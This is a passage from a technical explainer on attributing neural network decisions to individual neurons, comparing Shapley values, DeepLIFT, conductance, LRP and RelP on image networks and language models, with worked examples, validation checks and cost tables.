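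The sharp contrast with random removal is good evidence that the network depends on very few filters. It is weaker evidence that Shapley values explain decisions better than conductance does. The test measures accuracy after filters are fixed at their mean, the same quantity used to compute the Shapley values, while conductance measures shares of a class score. Many of the top 100 filters are also in early layers, where the ones Ghorbani and Zou visualized respond to colour and texture. All later layers depend on such filters, so removing them would damage nearly every decision without explaining why the network labels one photograph a zebra and another a horse.

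The class-specific version addresses this by using accuracy on one class as V and excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four classes, removing the top 40 remaining filters badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. V can also be any other performance measure, including an attacker's success rate.

Tests on other networks since these 2020 results suggest that the concentration depends partly on training. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) computed Shapley values for a small network with 200 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits. The network was trained with and without regularization, a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after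 the top 40 were removed. Ghorbani and Zou had similarly found that SqueezeNet withstood removals better when trained with dropout, which switches filters off at random during training. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. Each expert is a whole subnetwork, so this is a much coarser test. They ranked the experts on simple arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems, where it normally got about 65% right. Removing the top 40 experts lowered this to zero, while removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered it by only 14 points. Removing a single high-scoring expert lowered accuracy about as much as removing those 70. Because the ranking and the test used different tasks, this result is less circular than the original one.

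Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used the same three shortcuts to choose which filters to preserve as a network learns a series of tasks. After training ResNet-18, an image network, on each task, they froze the filters with the highest values so that later training could not overwrite them. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small images, average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 64.0% for an older method that also freezes part of the network. This suggests that filters with high values are worth keeping, though the two methods may differ in more than the choice of filters. They consider the computation needed to estimate the values the method's main practical limitation, because it grows with the width of the network.

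High values also don't show that a task needs those neurons in general, because all these studies ablate parts of a trained network without retraining it. *TopoSHAP* (2026) tested the effect of retraining in networks for graph-like data. It treated six types of connection as the units, trained a separate network for each of the 64 possible subsets, and computed Shapley values from those networks. These values correlated only weakly (0.23) with the values from masking one trained network. Differences in data and scoring probably explain some of the gap, but a network trained without a unit may well learn to do without it.

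### All the scores on the cat network

The table gives each method's scores for the cat photograph, with the blank photograph as the reference wherever a method needs one. For ablation, a positive score means that removing the neuron lowers s.

| Method | a1 | a2 | a3 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
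| LRP, bias's share discarded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on a layer's activations, from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Single ablation to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single ablation to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley, one layer at a time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
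| Shapley, all layers together | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |

Activation ignores everything after the neuron, while the gradient and internal influence measure sensitivity, which is why the inactive beak neuron gets −2.

Gradient × activation and LRP give the ears 0 because neither method passes anything through c while it is off. Single ablation also gives them 0, because removing one ear always leaves the other as a backup.

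Neuron c gets a score of 0 when its absent state is zero and 1 when that state is its value on the blank photograph, except in the combined Shapley calculation, where c shares the one point with the ears.

DeepLIFT, conductance and the layer-by-layer Shapley values agree here, partly because the two ears have equal weights. With the unequal weights from the previous section, c = ReLU(1 − a1 − 3·a2), DeepLIFT and conductance both give the ears 0.25 and 0.75. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 each, because either ear on its own still raises s to 1. The Shapley split is the better guide to which neurons could support the decision alone, while the 0.25 and 0.75 split describes how strongly each one influenced it.

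## Comparing the methods in reliability and cost

The cat network is small enough that we can trace why the methods disagree. A real network has too many neurons for that, so a list of top-ranked neurons needs a separate check. The same check works whichever method produced the list.

### Checking a set of neurons

1. Choose the set on one batch of inputs, with its size fixed in advance (for example, the top 1% of a layer).
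2. Ablate the set, leave the rest of the layer intact and record how far the output falls.
3. Do the reverse: keep the set and ablate the rest of the layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of the same size from the same layer, and with the layer's most active neurons.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on inputs that played no part in choosing the set.
6. Choose the set again with a different propagation rule and a different reference, and count how many neurons are on both lists.

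Two numbers summarize steps 2 and 3. Let N be all the neurons in the layer, and let V(S) be the output when the neurons in S keep their activations and the others take their reference values. Then

faithfulness(S) = [V(S) − V(∅)] / [V(N) − V(∅)]

completeness(S) = [V(N) − V(N∖S)] / [V(N) − V(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the output that a set of neurons restores on its own, and completeness is the share lost when the set is removed. Some papers instead report completeness as the share that remains, in which case lower is better. Completeness of scores, also called conservation, is a different property that concerns only the total of a layer's scores.

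In the cat network, c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3. With the blank photograph as the reference, V(∅) = 0 and V(N) = 1.

| Set S | Output with only S | Output without S | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 and a3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One ear alone restores the whole score, but removing it changes nothing because the other ear is enough to produce the same score. The opposite happens when the output depends on both neurons together. In the earlier network that outputs the lesser of two activations, the output falls to 0 whether a neuron is removed or is the only one kept. Each neuron then has a completeness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0. A study that reports only one of these two numbers can therefore miss that a neuron has a backup or that it works only in combination with another.

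Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the neurons left out lower the class's score. If the photograph also shows something slightly like a beak, so that a3 = 0.25, the full network gives s = 0.5, but the two ear neurons alone give s = 1, a faithfulness of 2. Leaving out such neurons probably also explains the "chainsaw" result of Leino and colleagues, where a few selected neurons recognized far more images than the full network did.

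Comparing against random sets matters even in this small example, because any two of the three neurons include an ear. Every random pair therefore has a faithfulness of 1, and only completeness separates the two ears from the other pairs. In a ReLU network, many neurons are inactive on any given input, and setting them to zero changes nothing. A random set full of inactive neurons is too easy to beat, so it is better to draw the random sets from the active neurons. If the chosen set were no better than a random one, it would have a 1% chance of beating all of 99 random sets.

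The most active neurons are a harder baseline for attribution to beat. On the cat photograph, they are the two ear neurons, so this input gives no evidence that attribution adds anything to activation. Suppose the layer also had a fur detector with an activation of 3 that fed neither c nor s. The two most active neurons would then be the fur detector and one ear neuron, with a completeness of 0.

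Step 6 is likely to matter more in early layers. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* compared selecting neurons in VGG-16 by the size of gradient × activation with selecting them by integrated gradients on the activations. The two selections overlapped more and more toward the final layers.

### DeepLIFT against conductance

In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They scored the neurons in two convolutional layers, using an all-black image as the reference. They tested the scores with the group ablation described earlier, which removes the 10% of a layer's neurons that changed most. They measured error as the gap between the actual change in the top class score (minus the mean over classes) and the sum of the removed neurons' scores.

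| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564.1 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,082.6 |

Default DeepLIFT, which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, had a 43% lower error than the Rescale version in layer 2, but only a 7% lower error in layer 1. The other methods had almost equal errors. Taking 100 integration steps instead of 10 didn't reduce the error of Neuron Integrated Gradients (the fast version of conductance), so the errors come from adding up individual scores, not from too coarse an integral.

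The plain gradient did as well as the integral, which suggests that saturation hardly affected this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere and don't recommend gradient × difference in most cases. The comparison covers one small network and one kind of ablation. It also provides little evidence about how well the methods rank neurons, because neurons were chosen for ablation by the size of their change, and the methods were used only to predict the result.

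The running times overstate the difference in computation. The code put only one image's integration steps in each batch, so 10 steps left most of the GPU unused. Running 100 steps took only 1.9 times as long as running 10. If the running time is a fixed overhead plus a constant amount per step, the overhead was about 506 seconds and each step took about 5.8 seconds. Without the overhead, 10 steps would take about 58 seconds, roughly four times as long as DeepLIFT instead of 37 times.

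A more recent study, *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (Luenam, Spanopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used both kinds of score in combining separately trained networks into one without retraining it on the task. The algorithm groups neurons from the parent networks that respond similarly, then fits each neuron of the new network to its group's weighted average. The weights are either equal or proportional to the neurons' attribution scores. If the scores identify the neurons worth preserving, weighting by score should produce a more accurate network than weighting equally.

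The table shows the accuracy of the network made by fusing two VGG11 image networks. These parent networks had learned either different classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or all ten.

| Grouping | Parents trained on | Equal weights | Conductance | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Different classes | 51.9% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| Clustering | Different classes | 78.6% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
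| One-to-one matching | All classes | 87.0% | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Clustering | All classes | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.3% |

Conductance and DeepLIFT are within a point of each other in every row. Luenam and colleagues ran DeepLIFT in Captum, which supports only the Rescale rule, so their result agrees with the near-tie between Rescale and Neuron Integrated Gradients on MNIST. There seems to be little reason to compute the integral instead of using Rescale.

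Whether the scores helped depended on which classes the parents knew. A network that has never seen a truck may have many neurons that produce only noise on trucks, and the weights keep these from diluting the useful neurons they are matched with. When both parents knew every class, one-to-one matching did about 13 points worse with the weights, presumably because they discounted neurons that were still useful. The study concludes that equal weights "rarely outperformed" the other two, which is fair across its experiments but obscures this large exception.

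### Scores that barely depend on the later layers

A good score should change when it is computed for a different class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that the scores from many backward-propagation methods hardly change. They tested a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. The affected methods included guided backpropagation and LRP with either the positive-only rule or the common alpha-beta setting (α = 2, β = 1). Scores from DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule did change with the class. They count the basic rule as a gradient method because it equals gradient × activation in these networks.

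Their explanation for the positive-only rule is simple linear algebra. At each layer, the rule multiplies the list of relevance values by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75% of its relevance to the one directly below it and 25% to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and class B starts with all its relevance on the right.

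| Layers passed | Class A (left, right) | Class B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.5625, 0.4375 | 0.4375, 0.5625 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

Each layer takes a weighted average of the values above it, which halves the difference between the classes. After ten layers, the starting class has almost no effect on the result. In general, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 under mild conditions. Such a matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list, so the layers near the output, which make the final choice between classes, can change the size of the scores but not their proportions.

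Negative shares can prevent this convergence. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1, class A would go from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and then (2.5, −1.5), and the classes would move apart. But negative shares do not always work, as the result for α = 2 and β = 1 shows. Larger values of α and β can stop the convergence, but they also produce noisy scores.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative contributions switch sign when they pass through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this switching, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

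They measured convergence in three ways:

- **Changing the class.** They compared the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for a random class, using SSIM, an index of image similarity that is 1 for identical images. For the converging methods, it was very close to 1, while for the rest it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
- **Randomizing the weights.** They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and found the same split between the methods.
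- **Randomizing the relevance.** They left the network alone, started the backward pass from pairs of random lists and measured how closely the results aligned in each layer. All the converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions, except that α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16.

The measurements cover heatmaps and whole lists of relevance values, not the ranking of the top neurons. Still, the argument applies to any hidden layer far enough from the output. The last hidden layer is the least affected because it is only one step away, and early layers are the most affected.

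Many LRP users mix rules, but this only partly solves the problem. Sixt and colleagues tried the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule below them. In VGG-16, this let the final layers change how much relevance each region of the image received, but not the proportions within a region. This is less useful for ranking filters, because the class affects where the evidence is more than which filters supply it. In ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem at all. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts the scores for an opposite class, doesn't remove the convergence either, but it makes the remaining difference visible.

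### The case against randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom also developed LRP, object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* to ranking attribution methods by randomizing the network's weights. They point to a conflict with another kind of test. When they blurred the 30 highest-scoring image regions and measured how far the network's output fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation does worse than those three on the randomization test.

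One of their explanations is that noise gets an excellent result. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two heatmaps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance near 0, which makes the factor almost 0. A method that produced a new random map each time would appear to respond perfectly to the change in weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so gradient-based methods get part of their good results for the wrong reason.

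Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the upper layers shouldn't completely change a faithful explanation. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, such as a smooth lake, no upper layer can make it relevant. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer inside ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, and a faithful explanation should reflect that similarity.

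Their most relevant result for scoring neurons concerns large activations. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any activation in the other. They prove that if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much. Highly active neurons therefore tend to get high scores whatever the layers above them have learned, which is a good reason to compare every set with the most active neurons, as in step 4.

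Binder and colleagues argue convincingly against ranking methods by their similarity scores, but they accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation responds to the weights at all. Their own blurring test also has problems, because blurred images are unusual inputs and guided backpropagation does well on it despite producing nearly the same heatmap for every class.

But the objections weaken the convergence result much less. Two of the three measurements by Sixt and colleagues leave the weights intact, and noise cannot explain a similarity close to 1. The main text of the reply doesn't address the matrix argument. With any LRP rule, scoring the same layer for a second class is a sensible precaution that takes one more backward pass. If the top neurons are nearly the same for both classes, the list doesn't explain why the network chose one over the other.

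### Sets that matter only together

Even accurate scores for single neurons can fail to reveal an important pair. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two neurons, p and q, is active, and all four combinations are equally common. The table shows how far the output drops when p, q or both are set to 0.

| p | q | Output | Drop without p | Drop without q | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
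| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each neuron's average effect is 0, although together the two determine the output completely. Averaging absolute values would give both neurons nonzero scores here. It would not help with the cat's ears, where each single ablation has zero effect on the photograph itself.

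In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) search for whole sets of neurons. Working back from the output, they look in each layer for the set that carries the most mutual information about the set chosen in the layer above. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, neither p nor q alone carries any information about the output, but together they carry one bit, which is all the information the output contains.

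Finding the best set of neurons exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in large cases. Vu and colleagues instead look for a layer's Markov blanket, the smallest set of neurons that leaves the rest of the layer with no further information about the output. They prove that searching layer by layer would find every neuron in this blanket, so they can search each layer separately. A statistical procedure called knockoffs then selects neurons by comparing them with artificial copies that have no link to the output. It controls the expected proportion of wrong selections, but not the number of neurons missed.

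NeuCEPT uses the neurons it identifies to divide a network's predictions into groups that the network seems to process differently. In one test, a network learned to recognize all ten digits and was then retrained to tell odd from even. The groups based on NeuCEPT's neurons matched the original digits best when there were five groups, the number of digits in each class. On photographs, the number of groups was less clear.

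A medical example suggests why such groups are useful. In the NeuCEPT study, CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, was right in 60.6% of its positive predictions. NeuCEPT found one group of 180 predictions in which it was right in 91.3% of cases and another of 150 in which it was right in only 36.7%. In the unreliable group, the evidence tended to come from the edges of the image instead of the lungs.

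Finding these neurons is slightly different from finding the neurons that account for a decision. In Inception-v3, NeuCEPT picked a neuron that was active for one group of goldfish pictures and inactive for another, and that was not among the neurons most active for goldfish. Such a neuron is informative about how goldfish pictures differ. A neuron that responds to every goldfish could supply most of the class score without distinguishing the groups. The smallest informative set also tends to leave out backup neurons. If two ear neurons always have the same activation, knowing one is enough, so the search could return only one of them and fail the completeness check.

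### When a search for the smallest set goes wrong

Another way to find a set is to prune the network, which means removing as many neurons as possible while keeping the output the same. The critical-pathways study found that this can select neurons that had no part in the original decision. A two-neuron example shows how:

h = ReLU(1 − a)

s = a + h

When a = 1, h is inactive and s = 1. Setting a to 0 switches h on, so h = 1 and s is still 1. A pruning algorithm could therefore discard a, keep h, and still get a perfect faithfulness score of 1, although h was inactive on the actual input.

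To test how severe this problem could get, the researchers designed a pruning algorithm to select such neurons. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest gradient × activation and never removes an inactive one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been inactive before pruning. An existing method, which learns a gate for each neuron and starts every gate at 1, did much better, but about 8% of the neurons it kept had also been inactive before pruning.

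The 69% figure comes from a deliberate worst case and doesn't describe normal pruning. A keep-only test should hold inactive neurons in later layers at their original values. In the example, with h held at 0, removing a lowers s from 1 to 0.

The study recommends selecting neurons by their individual contributions instead, with zero as the reference. As evidence, the researchers restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximized its response to a photograph of figs. The image showed figs when the neurons were chosen by contribution, but looked like noise with most of the pruned sets.

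This is good evidence against careless pruning, but measuring each neuron's contribution separately can still misjudge neurons that have backups or partners. The zero reference also excludes neurons like c in the cat network, which raise the score by being inactive. So an inactive neuron in a selected set is worth checking, but it isn't always a mistake.

### What each method costs

The table counts passes through the network for one input. The last column uses a layer of 500 neurons.

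| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP, one class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Contrastive LRP | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Conductance, n steps | n + 1 | n | 101 (n = 50) |
| Single ablation of N neurons | N + 1 | 0 | 501 |
| Shapley values, P random orders | About P × N | 0 | About 500,000 (P = 1,000) |
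| Exact Shapley values | 2^N | 0 | About 3 × 10^150 |
| Checking one set against R random sets | 2R + 6 | 0 | 204 (R = 99) |

DeepLIFT needs only one forward pass per input if all inputs share a reference, because the reference values can be stored. The Shapley row leaves out Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts, which greatly reduce the computation but still leave a lot of it. NeuCEPT needs one forward pass per input, but it also needs many inputs and a statistical search afterward. The check in the last row covers steps 2 to 4, including the set of most active neurons and the two outputs V(N) and V(∅). It takes more computation than finding the set with DeepLIFT, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

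For a first ranking in an image network, DeepLIFT with its default rules seems the best choice when a sensible reference exists. It handles saturation, did best on MNIST, and passed the test of later layers. If no reference makes sense, LRP is the next choice, with the basic or epsilon rule near the output. LRP's positive-only rule is a poor choice for comparing classes, especially in early layers. In language models, RelP, a method based on LRP, is an alternative to integrated gradients that takes less compute.

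Conductance is worth the extra computation for comparing neurons across networks, because it doesn't depend on how a network implements the same function. Single ablation suits a claim about a particular neuron, and NeuCEPT suits a class that may contain several kinds of cases.

Shapley values give the most information about backups and partners, and they are practical to compute for a short list of neurons. If only DeepLIFT's top ten neurons are players and the rest of the layer keeps its actual values, an exact calculation takes 2^10 = 1,024 forward passes per input. If all ten values are close to zero despite the neurons' high DeepLIFT scores, the neurons probably have backups outside the list, and the next step is to try a longer one.

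## Finding neurons in language models with relevance rules

A language model is also a classifier, with the tokens in its vocabulary as classes. At each position in a text, it computes one logit per token and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should score "have" above "has". The difference between those two logits is a natural output to divide among the neurons.

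Dividing a language model's output among its neurons is harder than doing so in an image network. In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule equals gradient × activation, and the scores add up to the output, apart from the biases' share. Transformers also contain layers that multiply or divide activations by one another. In those layers, the gradient × activation scores can add up to zero or to twice the output.

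### Rules for the layers of a transformer

Gradient × activation loses relevance at normalization layers. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list. For the list (1, 7), the root mean square is 5, so the results are 0.2 and 1.4. The 1.4 comes from the 7, but gradient × activation gives the 7 a score of 0.028 and the 1 a score of −0.028, for a total of 0. The total has to be 0 because doubling both numbers leaves the results unchanged. Freezing the divisor, or treating it as a constant in the backward pass, fixes this. The gradient of the 1.4 with respect to the 7 is then 1/5, so the 7 gets a score of 7 × 1/5 = 1.4, and the 1 gets 0.

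Attention needs a similar fix. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention module, computes a sum of information from earlier tokens, weighted by attention weights. These weights also depend on the input, which again breaks conservation. Freezing them assigns all the credit to the information that the head copies, so a neuron that only helps to set the weights, for instance by marking a word as the subject, gets none. LRP likewise gives no credit to the gates of an LSTM when it assigns all the relevance to the signal.

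Newer models often replace the ReLU with SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At z = 2, the output is 1.76 but gradient × input is 2.18. Holding σ(z) constant at 0.88 when taking the gradient gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the output. This constant is the ratio of output to input, which LRP already uses in place of the slope.

Gradient × value counts the output twice when two values are multiplied. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and an up value. If the gate value is 3 and the up value is 4, the activation is 12. The gradient of the activation is 4 with respect to the gate value and 3 with respect to the up value, so gradient × value assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24. The half rule halves both gradients, so each value gets 6 and the total equals the activation, 12.

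Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the half rule restores conservation for a whole gated MLP. Once σ is frozen, doubling the MLP's input quadruples its output, and for any such function gradient × input equals twice the output. Without the half rule, credit that passed through five gated MLPs in a row would be 2⁵ = 32 times too large. Credit that skipped those layers would be unaffected, so the ranking of the neurons would change too.

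### How RelP scores a neuron

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine these rules into a method called relevance patching:

1. Run the model on the input and store every activation.
2. Run it on a matched counterfactual, such as the same sentence with "secretary" instead of "secretaries", and store those activations too.
3. Run one backward pass from the logit difference. Freeze the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the σ factors, and halve the gradients at each multiplication.
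4. Multiply the resulting gradient for each neuron by the difference between its two activations.

Without a counterfactual, one can skip step 2 and multiply by the activation itself. Like LRP, this version gives every inactive neuron a score of 0.

However, the conservation proof covers only the version that multiplies by the activation. Suppose the gate value is 3 on the input and 2 on the counterfactual, while the up value is 4 on both. The product falls from 12 to 8, a change of 4, but the half rule gives the gate ½ × 4 × (3 − 2) = 2 and the up value 0. The scores therefore cover only half of the change, whereas they would cover all of it if both values were 0 on the counterfactual. Close counterfactuals are otherwise the best kind, but they make RelP undercount effects that pass through gates in later layers.

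RelP approximates activation patching, which copies a component's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run and records the change in output. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching, which makes the same approximation using an ordinary gradient, on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The table shows how well each method's scores for MLP outputs correlated with those from activation patching.

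| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement is large in most of the models. RelP still did well on two of the three Gemma2 and Qwen2 models, which have gated MLPs, so the undercounting doesn't seem to do much harm on this task. The result for Qwen2-7B is more worrying because it was the largest model tested. RelP's correlations on that model were also below 0.65 for attention outputs and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

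The experiment has two limits for finding neurons. The researchers summed the scores within each module's output, so the correlations describe whole modules rather than individual neurons. They also left the attention weights unfrozen. RelP gained less for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small it did slightly worse than attribution patching (0.962 against 0.979).

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

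Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently and adopted the name RelP, applied it to single MLP neurons. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 such neurons, and did freeze the attention weights. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject in four subtasks, which ranged from short openings such as "The parents" (are/is) to sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb. Each subtask had 300 sentence pairs for scoring the neurons and 40 for testing.

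The researchers ranked the units by score, kept the top k and set the rest to their mean activations. They then measured faithfulness and completeness, with 0 representing perfect completeness. They first scored the units with integrated gradients and found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They suggest this is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes training more likely to give individual activations their own roles, while nothing similar applies to the entries of the output.

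Replacing integrated gradients with RelP shrank the circuits further. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. It also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when scoring used no counterfactual sentences, which is useful because most real text doesn't come in matched pairs.

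Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the same neuron can be counted several times among the 200. One neuron in layer 19 was among the top neurons at three positions in the same sentence template. They also considered only MLP neurons. The attention heads seem to have kept working normally, so the 200 neurons reproduce the behaviour together with all the model's attention heads.

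On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods, RelP tied with a version of attribution patching on Llama 3.1. Both averaged 0.08 on a measure of how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of different sizes, so Arora and colleagues are too generous when they also call RelP the best method on the benchmark. The tie doesn't contradict RelP's advantage for single neurons, because the benchmark scores connections between whole attention heads and MLPs.

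### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The agreement task has only two possible answers. To test a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to infer Texas from Dallas, since the question doesn't name the state. An earlier study had traced this step in another model using learned features instead of neurons.

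RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, each with a score of at least 0.5% of the output (the sum of the five highest logits). The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written earlier. These 23 neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

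Arora and colleagues don't explain this failure. The "state" neurons may have backups elsewhere, or the model may not need a general representation of a state once it represents "Texas". The neurons' descriptions could also be wrong. The group passed the attribution threshold and had plausible labels, but it didn't control the answer. The other five results are weaker than they look because the researchers chose both the neurons and the constants by hand.

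A test of one neuron is more convincing because it covers all 50 questions. The top-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many tokens. Their choice of output may have made some of this work necessary, because a sum of raw logits also gives credit to neurons that raise every token's score equally. Some of the 12 may have been such neurons, and using the difference between the logits for "Austin" and "Texas" might have excluded them automatically.

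The researchers also scored neurons on 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron whose score separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest. One neuron supplied 2.4% of the output on average when the sum ended in 1, and 0.04% otherwise. Its description mentions only the word "and" before lists and omits its contribution to arithmetic, because the description is based on texts that activate the neuron. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should be of little use for decimal addition, and found none.

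### How long a list one can trust

These circuits depend on the cutoff chosen for the list of neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested how much such a list changes with the details of the method. They also studied subject-verb agreement, in pythia-1b, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons. They scored the neurons on 400 sentence pairs of the form "The key to the cabinet".

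| Change to the method | Shared among the top 50 | Shared among the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients instead of RelP | 44 | – |
| Difference in activation instead of activation | 50 | 944 |
| Letting gradients pass through later MLPs instead of blocking them | 42 | 356 |

RelP and integrated gradients give nearly the same top 50 neurons, so the slower method adds little here. RelP took about 40 seconds per token position, and integrated gradients took about two minutes. However, the two methods share much of their computation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an ablation.

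The last row shows a much larger effect further down the list. Suppose an early neuron acts only by switching on a later one, which then adds 1 to the logit difference. If the backward pass blocks gradients through other MLPs, the later neuron gets 1 and the early one gets 0. If it lets them through, both get 1, just as the ears and c in the cat network can each get the same point in their own layers. Both settings are valid, but the first measures direct effects and the second measures total effects.

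With 42 shared neurons in the top 50, at most 314 of the remaining 974 places can match, or about a third. This is still far more than chance, since two random lists of 1,024 would share about eight neurons at most. But a claim that the 700th-ranked neuron takes part in agreement would probably depend on a technical setting that few readers would notice.

Ablation doesn't settle which of the two long lists is right. Yao and colleagues measured necessity, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when a set of neurons is held at its mean activations. They also measured sufficiency, the share of the switch to the other verb that results from copying in the set's activations from the opposite sentence. Together with the main attention heads, both lists of 1,024 neurons scored about 95% or more on both measures. The top 16 neurons alone supplied between 52% and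 66% of what the full lists added to the heads. The neurons near the top account for much of the effect, so two long lists can both score well while sharing only a third of their members.

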